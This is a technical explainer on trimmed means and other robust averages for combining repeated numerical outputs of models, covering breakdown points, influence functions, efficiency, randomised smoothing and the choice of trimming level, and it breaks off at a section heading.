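# Trimmed means and other robust averages of repeated model outputs

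## Repeated outputs and ways to average them

A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the smallest and largest numbers in a list and takes the ordinary mean of the rest. It is a compromise between the mean, which uses every number, and the median, which uses only the middle one or two. Statisticians have recommended it since the 1960s for measurements that contain occasional gross errors. Machine-learning researchers now also use it to combine many numerical outputs of a model into one answer, sometimes with a proof that small changes to the model's input cannot change that answer much.

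A single wildly wrong number can make a mean useless. A median stays reasonable even when almost half the numbers are wildly wrong, but it is less precise than a mean when all of them are sound. The share of bad data an average can tolerate is called its breakdown point, and the precision it keeps on good data is called its efficiency. Trimming lets the user choose a compromise between the mean and the median, but it is hard to know how much to trim.

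### Why one model gives many numbers

A language model usually generates each token (a word, part of a word or a digit) by picking at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce a different number on every run. People who want a single number therefore run the model repeatedly and combine the answers. For instance, *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) tested two small language models on predicting how much memory a program uses, and reported the median of 128 answers per program.

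Other models return the same number every time they receive the same input, so the user adds noise to vary the outputs. The driving models in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) process many copies of one input, each with fresh random noise, and the final prediction is the average over the copies. Users can also ask several models the same thing. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which concerns training language models on preference data, suggests a median or trimmed mean across models in case one occasionally produces an extreme value.

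Extreme values are common enough to matter, and their cause in language models is fairly well understood. Many of these models write a number as a few digits followed by an exponent token, which sets the power of ten. One wrong exponent turns 52 into 520 or 5.2 million. In *OmniPred* (2024), a language model that predicts the results of experiments often made this kind of mistake on realistic machine-learning tasks. With 64 samples per question, the median had an average error of 0.15 on those tasks, and the mean had an average error of 0.23. Both had an average error of 0.01 on synthetic functions that the model had learned almost perfectly, where it produced no extreme values.

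Better training data does not remove the risk. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) points out that a model can keep a tiny chance of producing an arbitrarily large number even when the true answers all lie in a limited range. Experiments in *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) found that number formats with no upper limit make this worse. Remedies such as sampling only from the most likely tokens change what the model produces, whereas a robust average can be applied to whatever outputs the model gives.

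Taking the median can't make a model accurate if its outputs are mostly wrong. The two small models in *Regression Language Models for Code* often wrote units, stray text or malformed numbers. Even after taking the median of 128 samples, their predictions had a rank correlation with the true memory use of only about 0.17 and 0.15 (1 would be a perfect ordering). A model with a different design and a dedicated vocabulary for numbers reached about 0.90.

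### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose a model has produced n outputs. Sort them from smallest to largest and write them as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎. The mean is their sum divided by n. The median is the middle output when n is odd; when n is even, the usual convention, which *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) also follows, is the midpoint of the two middle outputs. For the trimmed mean, choose a whole number k smaller than n/2, remove the k smallest and the k largest outputs, and average the n − 2k that remain. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, use this definition. With Tₖ for the trimmed mean, it reads

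$$T_k = \frac{x_{(k+1)} + x_{(k+2)} + \cdots + x_{(n-k)}}{n-2k}.$$

With k = 0 the formula gives the ordinary mean. With the largest k that leaves anything to average, it gives the median.

Take ten outputs from a model whose answers cluster around 50, one of which has a wrong exponent:

44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 520

The sum is 970, so the mean is 97, which is not close to any of the ten outputs. Removing one output from each end leaves eight with a sum of 406 and a mean of 50.75. Removing two from each end leaves six with a sum of 303, and removing three leaves four with a sum of 201. The same calculation can be repeated with the wild output made ten times larger, at 5,200.

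| Average | Wild output 520 | Wild output 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (k = 0) | 97 | 565 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 50.75 | 50.75 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 2 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 3 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
| Median | 50 | 50 |

Only the mean changes, because the others depend on the wild output's place in the order, which is last in both cases, and not on its size. Trimming with k = 1 would not protect against a second wild output on the same side, because it would remove only one of the two.

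The nine good outputs have a mean of exactly 50. The trimmed means are slightly higher because trimming removes values from both ends, while the error is only at the high end. With k = 1, the calculation drops 520 but also drops 44, which was a good output. The difference is small here because the good outputs are close together.

If a share c of the outputs takes some failure value V and the rest centre on the right answer, the mean approaches (1 − c) times the right answer plus c times V as more outputs are drawn. In the example, that is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 520 = 97, so drawing more outputs does not correct the error. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* uses a failure model of this form, in which the median still estimates the right answer.

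Even without failures, different averages can estimate different quantities. When the distribution of outputs is skewed, its mean and median differ, and what a trimmed mean estimates depends on the amount of trimming. The right choice depends on how errors are penalised, since the mean is the best single answer under squared error and the median is best under absolute error. The statistician John Tukey noted in *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) that the mean (if it exists), the median and every trimmed mean share the same centre when the distribution is symmetric, but the distribution of model outputs may not be.

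In practice, the three averages can differ far more than in the ten-number example. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports all three for the error scores of language-model forecasts. These scores cover many forecasts rather than repeated answers to one question, but the arithmetic is the same. For one set of forecasts by a 405-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, the mean score was 3.8 × 10¹², the 10% trimmed mean 4.3 × 10⁷ and the median 9.4 × 10³, so the median alone would make the model's errors look much smaller. The paper uses the trimmed mean as its main figure because it removes the forecasts that grew without limit but still reflects those that were merely bad.

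### What "10% trimming" means

Sources define the trimming percentage differently. In Excel it is the total share of values removed, so a setting of 0.2 on 20 values removes four, two from each end, according to Microsoft's *TRIMMEAN function* page. The statistics textbook page *Trimmed Mean* uses the same definition, so "trimmed 50%" drops a quarter of the scores at each end, and the median is the mean "trimmed 100%". SciPy, a widely used Python library, applies the percentage to each end separately. For the ten outputs and a setting of 0.2, Excel removes one value from each end and returns 50.75, while SciPy removes two from each end and returns 50.5.

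The trimming level α is the share of outputs removed from each end, so 10% trimming (α = 0.1) discards 20% of the outputs in total. The number removed from each end, k, is αn after rounding. In the example, k = 1, 2 and 3 correspond to α = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

With few outputs, the way the trimmed count is rounded can change the result a lot. The *Trimmed mean* page of r2spss documents that the statistical language R rounds this count down, while the package SPSS rounds it to the nearest whole number. With ten outputs and α = 0.08, αn is 0.8. Rounding down gives k = 0, so nothing is trimmed and the result is 97, while rounding to the nearest whole number gives k = 1 and a result of 50.75.

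### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns repeated outputs into a defence against an attacker who makes small, deliberate changes to a model's input. It began with classifiers, models that assign an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The user makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the class with the most votes. An attacker's change that is small compared with the noise can shift the vote only a little, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how little. If the top class has probability p_A on a noisy copy and the runner-up has probability p_B, no change to the input shorter than

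$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve, and r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The proof needs no knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, which is why the method scales to large networks. In practice the user has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave correct and certified answers on 49% of test images, against 67% correct with no attack. At a radius of 1.0, enough to change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, the certified figure was 37%.

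Regression, the task of predicting a number, can't use such a vote because two noisy copies of an input will rarely give exactly the same number. The natural substitute is to average the outputs, and *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) defines its smoothed model as the mean output over Gaussian noise. But while a classifier's worst mistake is one vote for the wrong class, a regression model's output may have no upper or lower limit.

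*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem precisely. The attacker knows everything about the model and the certification method, but can only change the input by a limited amount. The defender sees only inputs and outputs. Since a numerical output is rarely exactly right, the user also sets an accepted region, the range of outputs that count as close enough. For a system that works out a camera's position in a scene 100 metres square, the paper suggests that half a metre might be a reasonable tolerance. The certified radius is the largest change to the input for which the combined output provably stays in the accepted region with a probability the user has chosen in advance.

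Suppose the accepted region for the ten outputs is 40 to 60. Nine of the ten fall inside it, but the mean of all ten is 97, which falls outside. The defender cannot rule this out, because the defender doesn't know how far outside the region an unacceptable output may lie. A proof for the mean must therefore either assume some limit on the outputs or require all of them to be acceptable. The median avoids this problem, and *FS-IQA* (2025), a paper on models that score image quality, describes earlier defences that use the median. The trimmed mean tolerates up to k unacceptable outputs. If no more than k fall outside the region, every output left after trimming lies inside it, and so does their average.

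### From contaminated data to smoothed models

Tukey arrived at the trimmed mean by asking how much damage a little contamination does. His 1960 paper, as described in *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), considered two bell-curve populations with the same centre, one three times as spread out as the other, and mixed small amounts of the wider one into the narrower. About two observations in a thousand from the wider population, too few to notice by looking at the data, make the standard deviation a worse estimator than the average absolute deviation, even though the standard deviation is the textbook best estimator of spread for clean data. (Tukey gave the figure as 18 in a thousand, which Peter Huber later corrected.) *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) ranks the recognition of this sensitivity as Tukey's most decisive contribution to the field. For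 estimating a centre, the 1960 paper recommended the trimmed mean as a "frequently useful compromise".

Two years later, *The Future of Data Analysis* presented trimming as a remedy for "wild shots" and roughly estimated its effect on the variance of the average. For samples of 11 from a normal distribution, removing two observations from each end raised the variance from 0.091 to 0.102. For the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extremely long tails, the same trimming reduced the variance from infinite to finite. Tukey expected more from a gentler method, which he named Winsorising after his colleague Charles Winsor. It replaces each extreme value with the nearest unchanged value instead of deleting it (on the ten outputs with k = 1, the result is 50.9). Huber recounts that, some years later, trimming turned out to do what Winsorising was supposed to do.

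Engineers adopted the trimmed mean to clean signals. In *Alpha-trimmed means and their relationship to median filters*, Bednar and Watt (1984) slid a fixed-length window along a signal and computed the trimmed mean of the values inside it at each position. At α = 0.5 this is the median filter, which is used to smooth signals and images.

In 2024, Miri Rekavandi and colleagues adapted this filter by replacing the window on a signal with the outputs of one model on many noisy copies of one input. Their method, α-smoothing, ranges from the mean to the median depending on α, and rounds αn to the nearest whole number. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) extends the method to models whose outputs form several separate groups, by dividing the space of possible outputs into regions and trimming within a region.

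## Theory: how much bad data an average survives and how much precision it loses

Trimming protects an average against bad outputs but also discards good ones. Statistical theory can quantify both the protection and the loss of precision, mostly with short calculations.

### The breakdown point

An average's breakdown point is the smallest share of outputs whose replacement with arbitrary values can move the average without limit. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) traces the idea to Hodges in 1967 and the finite-sample definition to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

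The breakdown point of a trimmed mean that removes k outputs from each end is (k + 1)/n. If k of the n outputs are wrong, by any amount in either direction, the k + 1 smallest values must include at least one good output, so the lowest value left after trimming cannot lie below the lowest good output. Likewise, the highest value left cannot lie above the highest good output, so the trimmed mean stays within the range of the good outputs. If k + 1 outputs are wrong and all take the same huge value, trimming removes only k of them, and the remaining one can push the average as high as you like. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives the same formula, with k equal to αn rounded down.

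The mean is the case k = 0, so its breakdown point is 1/n. The median is the case with the largest k, and it breaks down when half the outputs are bad, or just over half if n is odd (5 of 10, or 6 of 11). *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) derives both results by counting how many values must go to infinity. For ten outputs, the breakdown point is 10% for the mean; 20%, 30% and 40% for k = 1, 2 and 3; and 50% for the median. As n grows, the mean's breakdown point shrinks towards zero and the trimmed mean's approaches α.

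Published breakdown points can differ slightly because some authors report the largest share of bad outputs an average survives, which is one output below the smallest share that can ruin it. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this convention and gives the median of ten outputs a breakdown point of 0.4. Other authors add bad values to the sample instead of replacing good ones, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/(n + 1).

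The formula describes the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the same side. Trimming one value from each end of the ten outputs in the previous section (44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57 and 520) gives a mean of 50.75. If 57 also becomes 520, trimming removes only one of the two wild values, and the trimmed mean rises to 108.6. If 44 becomes −400 instead, trimming removes both wild values and the mean stays at 50.75.

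### The influence function

The breakdown point only measures when an average fails completely, while the influence function measures how far a single added value moves it. Tukey's sensitivity curve, which Huber describes, is a simple version of the influence function for actual data. It is calculated by adding one value x to a sample and multiplying the resulting change in the average by the sample size. The table shows the averages themselves when a tenth value is added to the nine good outputs.

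| Added value | Mean | Trimmed mean, k = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 49.86 | 49 |
| 50 | 50 | 49.88 | 49.5 |
| 60 | 51 | 50.75 | 50 |
| 520 | 97 | 50.75 | 50 |

The mean moves in proportion to the added value. The trimmed mean also moves, but stops at 50.75. It does not return to 49.86 even when the added value is as extreme as 520. Trimming removes 520, but it removes only one value at the top, so 57, which would otherwise have been dropped, stays in the average. The median also stops moving, but it is sensitive to values near the middle. Adding an ordinary 50 shifts the median by half a unit and leaves the mean unchanged.

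Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, gives the large-sample version, which he had introduced in 1968. Let F be the distribution of the outputs, T(F) the value an average settles on when there are unlimited outputs, and δₓ a distribution that always gives the value x. Mix a tiny share t of δₓ into F and divide the change in the average by t:

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

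The influence of a value x on the mean is x minus the mean, so it grows linearly and without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median, every value above it has the same positive influence and every value below it has the same negative influence. On normal data with a standard deviation of 1, these influences are 1.25 and −1.25.

For the trimmed mean of a symmetric distribution centred on zero, let b be the value that an output exceeds with probability α. Then

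$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{1}{1-2\alpha} \times \begin{cases} -b & \text{if } x < -b \\ x & \text{if } -b \le x \le b \\ b & \text{if } x > b. \end{cases}$$

*Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2021) gives the general form of the trimmed mean's influence function, which allows different amounts of trimming at the two ends. The function is a straight line in the middle, like the mean's, and flat beyond the cuts, like the median's. On normal data with a share α trimmed from each end, it levels off at 1.83 standard deviations for α = 0.05, 1.60 for α = 0.10 and 1.35 for α = 0.25, approaching the median's 1.25 as α increases. With α = 0.10, if 1% of the data are outliers, they move the trimmed mean by at most about 0.016 standard deviations, however extreme they are.

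### The price in precision

With many outputs, the error of an average is close to the mean of the influences of the individual outputs. Its variance is therefore the average squared influence divided by n. For the trimmed mean of a symmetric distribution centred on zero with density f, this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(T_k) \approx \frac{1}{n(1-2\alpha)^2}\left(\int_{-b}^{b} x^2 f(x)\,dx + 2\alpha b^2\right).$$

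The integral comes from the outputs between the cuts, and the second term comes from the outputs beyond them. *Adaptive Choice of Trimming Proportions* (Jurečková, Koenker and Welsh, 1994) gives a version of the formula that does not assume a centre of zero.

For a standard normal distribution and α = 0.10, b is 1.28. The integral is 0.350 and the second term is 0.328. Dividing their sum by 0.8² gives 1.06, so the trimmed mean has 6% more variance than the mean. The mean is the best estimator on normal data, so the trimmed mean's efficiency is 1/1.06, or 0.94.

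The next table repeats the calculation for other trimming levels and for two distributions with more extreme values. One is the contaminated normal distribution from Tukey's 1960 paper, where the narrower population is a standard normal and one output in ten (c = 0.1) comes from the wider one. The other is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The last three columns give the variance multiplied by n, so lower is better.

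| Trimming level α | Efficiency, normal | Variance, normal | Variance, contaminated normal | Variance, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 0.10 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 0.35 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| 0.50 (median) | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

Compared with the mean, a lightly trimmed mean (α = 0.10) has only 6% more variance if the data are perfectly normal, but 28% less on the contaminated normal distribution and 46% less on Student's t. Using the median instead loses much of that gain, and on the contaminated normal distribution the median is no more precise than the mean.

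The contamination in Tukey's example is mild, since the wider distribution has the same centre and only three times the spread. Even so, Hampel puts the mean's efficiency at about 70% when the outlier share is 10%, while a 6% trimmed mean stays above about 95% for any outlier share from zero to 10%. Student's t with three degrees of freedom is an extreme case for careful measurements. Hampel cites Harold Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of observations, whose errors looked more like t-distributions with five to nine degrees of freedom. For those distributions, the mean is still 80% to 93% efficient.

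Much heavier tails require much more trimming. For the Cauchy distribution, Jurečková and colleagues give efficiencies of about 0.23, 0.42, 0.70 and 0.88 at α = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Their figures are for a slightly smoothed trimmed mean, which behaves almost identically to the ordinary one. The median's efficiency is 0.81, and the mean's is zero because its variance is infinite. If a language model occasionally writes a wrong exponent, its errors may be closer to this case than to a careful astronomer's measurement errors.

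Small differences in these efficiencies do not matter much. According to Kafadar, Tukey saw little sense in reading an efficiency more precisely than to within 10% of itself. According to Huber, Tukey told users to treat all efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same. The formula is only approximate for small n, but it is already close for 11 normal observations with two removed from each end, where it gives a variance of 0.103 and Tukey's estimate was 0.102.

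### Estimating the precision from the outputs

In practice nobody knows the distribution of a model's outputs, so the user has to estimate the variance of the trimmed mean from the same sample. Computing the usual standard error from the n − 2k remaining outputs, as if they were the whole sample, gives a value that is too low because trimming has removed the most extreme outputs. On normal data with α = 0.10, this standard error is about 28% too low.

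The correct standard error of the trimmed mean is calculated from the Winsorised outputs. Winsorising replaces each trimmed value with the nearest kept value, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the resulting n numbers divided by (1 − 2α)√n. This works because the influence function is flat beyond the cuts, so a value there affects the trimmed mean exactly as much as a value at the cut. For the ten outputs with k = 1, the Winsorised list is 46, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57, 57. Its standard deviation is 4.36, so the standard error is 1.7. The ordinary standard error of the mean for the original outputs is 47.

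Hampel works through a real dataset of the same size, the differences in extra sleep that ten patients got from two drugs. Statistics books had used these numbers for decades as an example of normally distributed data, although nine of them lie between 0 and 2.4 and the tenth is 4.6.

The mean is 1.58, the 10% trimmed mean 1.40, the 20% trimmed mean 1.33 and the median 1.30. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. The interval for the 20% trimmed mean, 0.87 to 1.79, is about half as long, while the interval for the median, 0.8 to 2.4, is only slightly shorter than the one for the mean. The example shows how much one suspicious value can reduce the mean's apparent precision, but not which average is closest to the true difference between the drugs, which is unknown.

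These standard errors assume that the trimmed mean follows a bell curve when n is large. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, proved that this holds only if the points where trimming cuts the distribution are uniquely defined. A model whose failures lie far from its good outputs can violate this condition. If exactly 10% of its outputs fail on the high side and α is 0.10, any point in the gap between the good outputs and the failures could serve as the upper cut. Trimming will then remove every failure from some samples but leave a few in others, where they pull the trimmed mean upwards. As a remedy, Stigler discusses a smoothly trimmed mean, in which an output's weight falls gradually towards the ends of the sorted list instead of dropping to zero at a cut.

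### What more outputs can repair

A user can make up for lost precision by running the model more times, which is easy when runs are inexpensive. The variance of each average, unless it is infinite, falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of outputs. On normal data, the median of 157 outputs is therefore as precise as the mean of 100. For the same precision, a 10% trimmed mean needs 106 outputs and a 25% trimmed mean needs 120.

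More runs do not change the breakdown point. Suppose a model fails on 10% of its runs, always on the high side, and the user trims 5% from each end. Out of 100 outputs, about ten are failures, and trimming removes five of them. Out of 10,000, about 1,000 are failures and trimming removes 500, so the share of failures among the remaining outputs is the same. If the outputs follow a Cauchy distribution, the mean of any number of them has the same distribution as a single output, so extra runs help only if the user switches to a different average.

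One-sided failures shift a robust average even below the breakdown point, and collecting more outputs does not remove the shift. Suppose 5% of the outputs are huge and positive and the rest are normal with a standard deviation of 1. As n grows, the 10% trimmed mean approaches a value about 0.09 above the true centre, and the median approaches one about 0.07 above it. With 100 outputs, the trimmed mean's random error is about 0.11, so the shift is hard to notice. With 1,000 outputs, the random error is below 0.04, and the shift accounts for most of the error.

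The offset is larger if an adversary chooses which good outputs to replace. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) distinguishes random contamination from an adversary who inspects the sample before replacing part of it. An adversary who replaces the lowest 5% of the outputs with huge ones shifts the 10% trimmed mean by 0.16 and the median by 0.13, close to twice as much as the same number of random failures would. The breakdown point is the same either way, because it depends only on how many outputs are bad.

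### Skewed outputs

The mean, the median and the trimmed mean have different targets when the good outputs are skewed. The exponential distribution, which often serves as a model of waiting times, shows how large the gap can be. It starts at zero, where it is densest, and has a long tail to the right. With a mean of 1, its median is ln 2, or 0.69, and with unlimited outputs the trimmed mean settles on

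$$1 + \frac{\alpha \ln \alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}.$$

| Trimming level α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value estimated | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When outputs have a long right tail, trimming the same number from each side lowers the average, because the outputs removed on the right are much further out than those removed on the left. With 100 outputs, the standard error of the mean is 0.10, already less than the 0.17 gap between the mean and the 10% trimmed mean. Collecting more outputs shrinks the standard error but not the gap, so the difference becomes clearer.

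Dhar and Chaudhuri prove in *On the Derivatives of Trimmed Mean* that the target of the trimmed mean falls steadily as α rises whenever a distribution is skewed to the right, meaning that the density at each lower cut is at least as high as at the matching upper cut. They use this result to check for skewness by computing the trimmed mean at a range of trimming levels and seeing whether it drifts. In simulations, they drew samples of 25 from a mixture in which 70% of the values centre on 0 and 30% on 5, and the trimmed mean, averaged over 50 samples, fell as α increased. The mean of that mixture is 1.5 and its median is about 0.57, so an arbitrary choice of α would have a large effect on the answer.

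You cannot tell from a drift whether the long tail is made of errors. If the tail consists of wrong exponents, a user would want to trim it. But if the true answer is an expected cost and large costs are possible, the tail is part of the answer and trimming it biases the estimate. Hampel gives incomes as an example of data where robust methods do not apply if one wants the expected value, and recommends paying "special attention and great care to the tails".

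### Other routes between the mean and the median

Trimming is one of several ways to combine the precision of the mean with the median's resistance to bad data. The alternatives differ in how they treat extreme outputs.

The Winsorised mean, which keeps extreme outputs but moves them in to the cuts, has the same breakdown point as the trimmed mean, (k + 1)/n. But it counts the two outputs at the cuts k + 1 times each, so random error in those two strongly affects the result. With α = 0.10, its variance is slightly lower than the trimmed mean's on normal data (1.04 against 1.06), but higher on the contaminated normal distribution (1.34 against 1.30) and much higher on Student's t (1.86 against 1.61). This is why the trimmed mean, rather than the Winsorised mean as Tukey had expected, has an influence function that follows the mean's up to a limit and then stays flat.

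Huber's estimator is the value T at which the deviations of the outputs from T add up to zero, once any deviation larger than a chosen limit is reduced to that limit. A very high limit gives the mean and a limit close to zero gives the median, according to the textbook page *Robust estimators*. The user usually sets the limit as a multiple, often 1.5, of a robust estimate of the spread. For the ten outputs, a spread based on the median distance from the median is 5.2, so the limit is 7.8. This reduces the deviation of the output 520 to 7.8 and gives a T of 50.9.

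With a fixed limit, Huber's estimator breaks down only when half the outputs are bad. The limit caps each output's influence on the estimate T, so a minority of bad outputs cannot offset the good ones and hold T far above them. The same holds when the limit depends on the median distance from the median. The estimator therefore has the same breakdown point as the median, with 96% efficiency on normal data. However, the median distance is zero when more than half the outputs are the same number, as sometimes happens with language models, and the calculation then fails. Trimming avoids this problem because it needs no estimate of spread.

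The Hodges-Lehmann estimator takes the mean of every pair of outputs and then the median of those means. For the ten outputs it gives 51. If a share c of the outputs is bad, about (1 − c)² of the pairs contain no bad output, and the median is safe as long as that is more than half. The breakdown point is therefore 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. The estimator's efficiency on normal data is 3/π, or about 0.955. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) cites this figure to justify using the two-sample version to compare clinical centres. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. If each output is also paired with itself, 128 outputs make 8,256 pairs and 10,000 outputs make about 50 million.

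The median of means averages first and discards later, the reverse of trimming. It divides the outputs into g blocks of equal size, takes the mean of each block and reports the median of those means. A bad output ruins its whole block, so one in each of half the blocks is enough to ruin the result, as *K-bMOM* (2020) points out. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) gives a breakdown point of at least g/(2n), and notes that g/2 outliers are not always enough, since several may land in the same block. The result also depends on which outputs share a block. Dividing the ten outputs into five pairs in sorted order gives 50, but pairing 44 with 520, 46 with 57 and so on gives 51.

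The median of means is imprecise on normal data. The block means are themselves close to normal, so taking their median instead of their mean loses about as much precision as it would on any normal data. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the efficiency of one such estimator, relative to the mean, tends to 2/π, or about 0.64, as the number of blocks grows. However, the median of means comes with a guarantee about how well it estimates the mean, even for skewed distributions. The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that whenever the variance is finite, its error is within a constant factor of what normal data would allow, with probability at least 1 − η. The user chooses η beforehand and then uses 8 ln(2/η) blocks, rounded up.

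For η = 0.05 that is 30 blocks. With 128 outputs, each block has about four, and 15 outliers in different blocks, about 12% of the outputs, can break the result. On the exponential distribution, the median of such block means converges to about 0.92, much closer to the true mean of 1 than the 0.82 of a trimmed mean with the same breakdown point, because averaging within blocks reduces the skew before the median is taken. A user who wants the mean of skewed outputs and has plenty of runs may find the smaller bias worth the loss of efficiency.

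Much of that loss comes from using each output in only one block. *Efficient median of means estimator* (2023) takes the median over overlapping blocks instead, and finds that a moderate number of the possible blocks is enough. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator is essentially the same idea with blocks of two. On normal data, using every pair rather than only non-overlapping pairs raises the efficiency from 0.64 to 0.955.

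The table compares the methods for large n. The last three columns again give the variance multiplied by n.

| Average | Breakdown point | Normal | Contaminated normal | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| Winsorised mean, α = 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.86 |
| Huber's estimator, limit 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
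| Hodges-Lehmann estimator | 0.29 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| Median of means, many large blocks | near 0 | 1.57 | 2.83 | 4.71 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.57 | 1.80 | 1.85 |

On these figures, Huber's estimator and the Hodges-Lehmann estimator are better choices than the trimmed mean. Huber's estimator is almost exactly as precise as a 10% trimmed mean and survives five times as many bad outputs. The Hodges-Lehmann estimator is more precise than a 25% trimmed mean on two of the three distributions and survives slightly more bad outputs. The trimmed mean's advantages are practical, since it takes only one sort and one sum, and the user sets its breakdown point directly through α. Huber warned against choosing an estimator by breakdown point alone. He called it just as foolish to insist uncritically on a breakdown point close to 50% as to uncritically use a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%.

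All of these methods let a wild output keep some influence. Other estimators reject distant outputs completely, and they did better in a simulation study at Princeton in 1970–71, which tested about 70 estimators on about 20 distributions, mostly with samples of 20. Hampel, who took part, reports that trimmed means, Huber's estimator and the Hodges-Lehmann estimator all performed well, but lost efficiency unnecessarily when there were very distant outliers. Simple rules that reject everything beyond a fixed distance and average the rest matched the best methods when the outliers were far from the other data. These rules did considerably worse than many other robust estimators when the distribution had somewhat heavier tails than the normal and there was no clear line between good and bad values.

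## Theory: how much to trim

A user of a trimmed mean must choose α. They can base the choice on a guess at the share of outliers, a limit on the loss of precision, or the outputs themselves. Each approach depends on an assumption that the outputs cannot fully confirm, and the damage from a wrong assumption varies a lot.

### Guessing the outlier share

Miri Rekavandi and colleagues say that α is typically chosen using prior knowledge of the outlier share, but concede that this knowledge "may not always be accurate". Suppose it is accurate, and 5% of a model's outputs are failures. Trimming 5% from each end removes 10% of the outputs, twice the share of failures.

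A 5% trim is too little when 5% of outputs fail on average. The failures may all lie on the same side, so that only half of the trimming can remove them. The number of failures also varies between samples. If each output fails independently with probability 0.05, a sample of 100 contains more than five failures 38% of the time. If those failures are all on the high side, at least one survives the trimming.

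Collecting more outputs does not fix this. With 10,000 outputs and 500 removed from each end, almost half of all samples still contain more than 500 failures. However, the safety margin becomes a smaller share of the sample as the number of outputs grows. The table gives the smallest k for which fewer than 1% of samples contain more than k failures.

| Outputs n | Expected failures | Smallest safe k | As a trimming level α |
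|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 67 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 551 | 0.055 |

This calculation guarantees only that the average stays within the range of the good outputs. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico prove a stronger result, a limit on the distance between the trimmed mean and the true mean μ of the good distribution. Their attacker may inspect the whole sample and then replace any outputs, as long as the replaced share is at most c. The user chooses a failure probability η and trims

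$$k = \lfloor cn \rfloor + \lceil \log(4/\eta) \rceil$$

outputs from each end, where the first term is rounded down, the second is rounded up and the logarithm is natural. If the good outputs have a finite standard deviation τ, then with probability at least 1 − η

$$|T_k - \mu| \le C\,\tau\left(\sqrt{c} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\eta)}{n}}\right),$$

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution. The √c term is the price of contamination, and no number of extra outputs reduces it. The other term is ordinary chance, which fades as n grows. For c = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the contamination term is 0.22 at any sample size, while the chance term is 0.24 for 100 outputs and 0.02 for 10,000.

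With n = 100, the rule gives k = 5 + 6 = 11, which happens to match the table. The two differ in larger samples because they define c differently. In the theorem, c is a cap on the share of outputs that are actually bad, so the margin stays at six and 1,000 outputs need k = 56. In the table, c is the chance that each output fails, so the margin has to grow with the number of failures. A user who knows only that chance should convert it to a cap before applying the theorem. For 100 outputs, the cap is 11 bad outputs, and adding six gives k = 17.

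### Why the rule works

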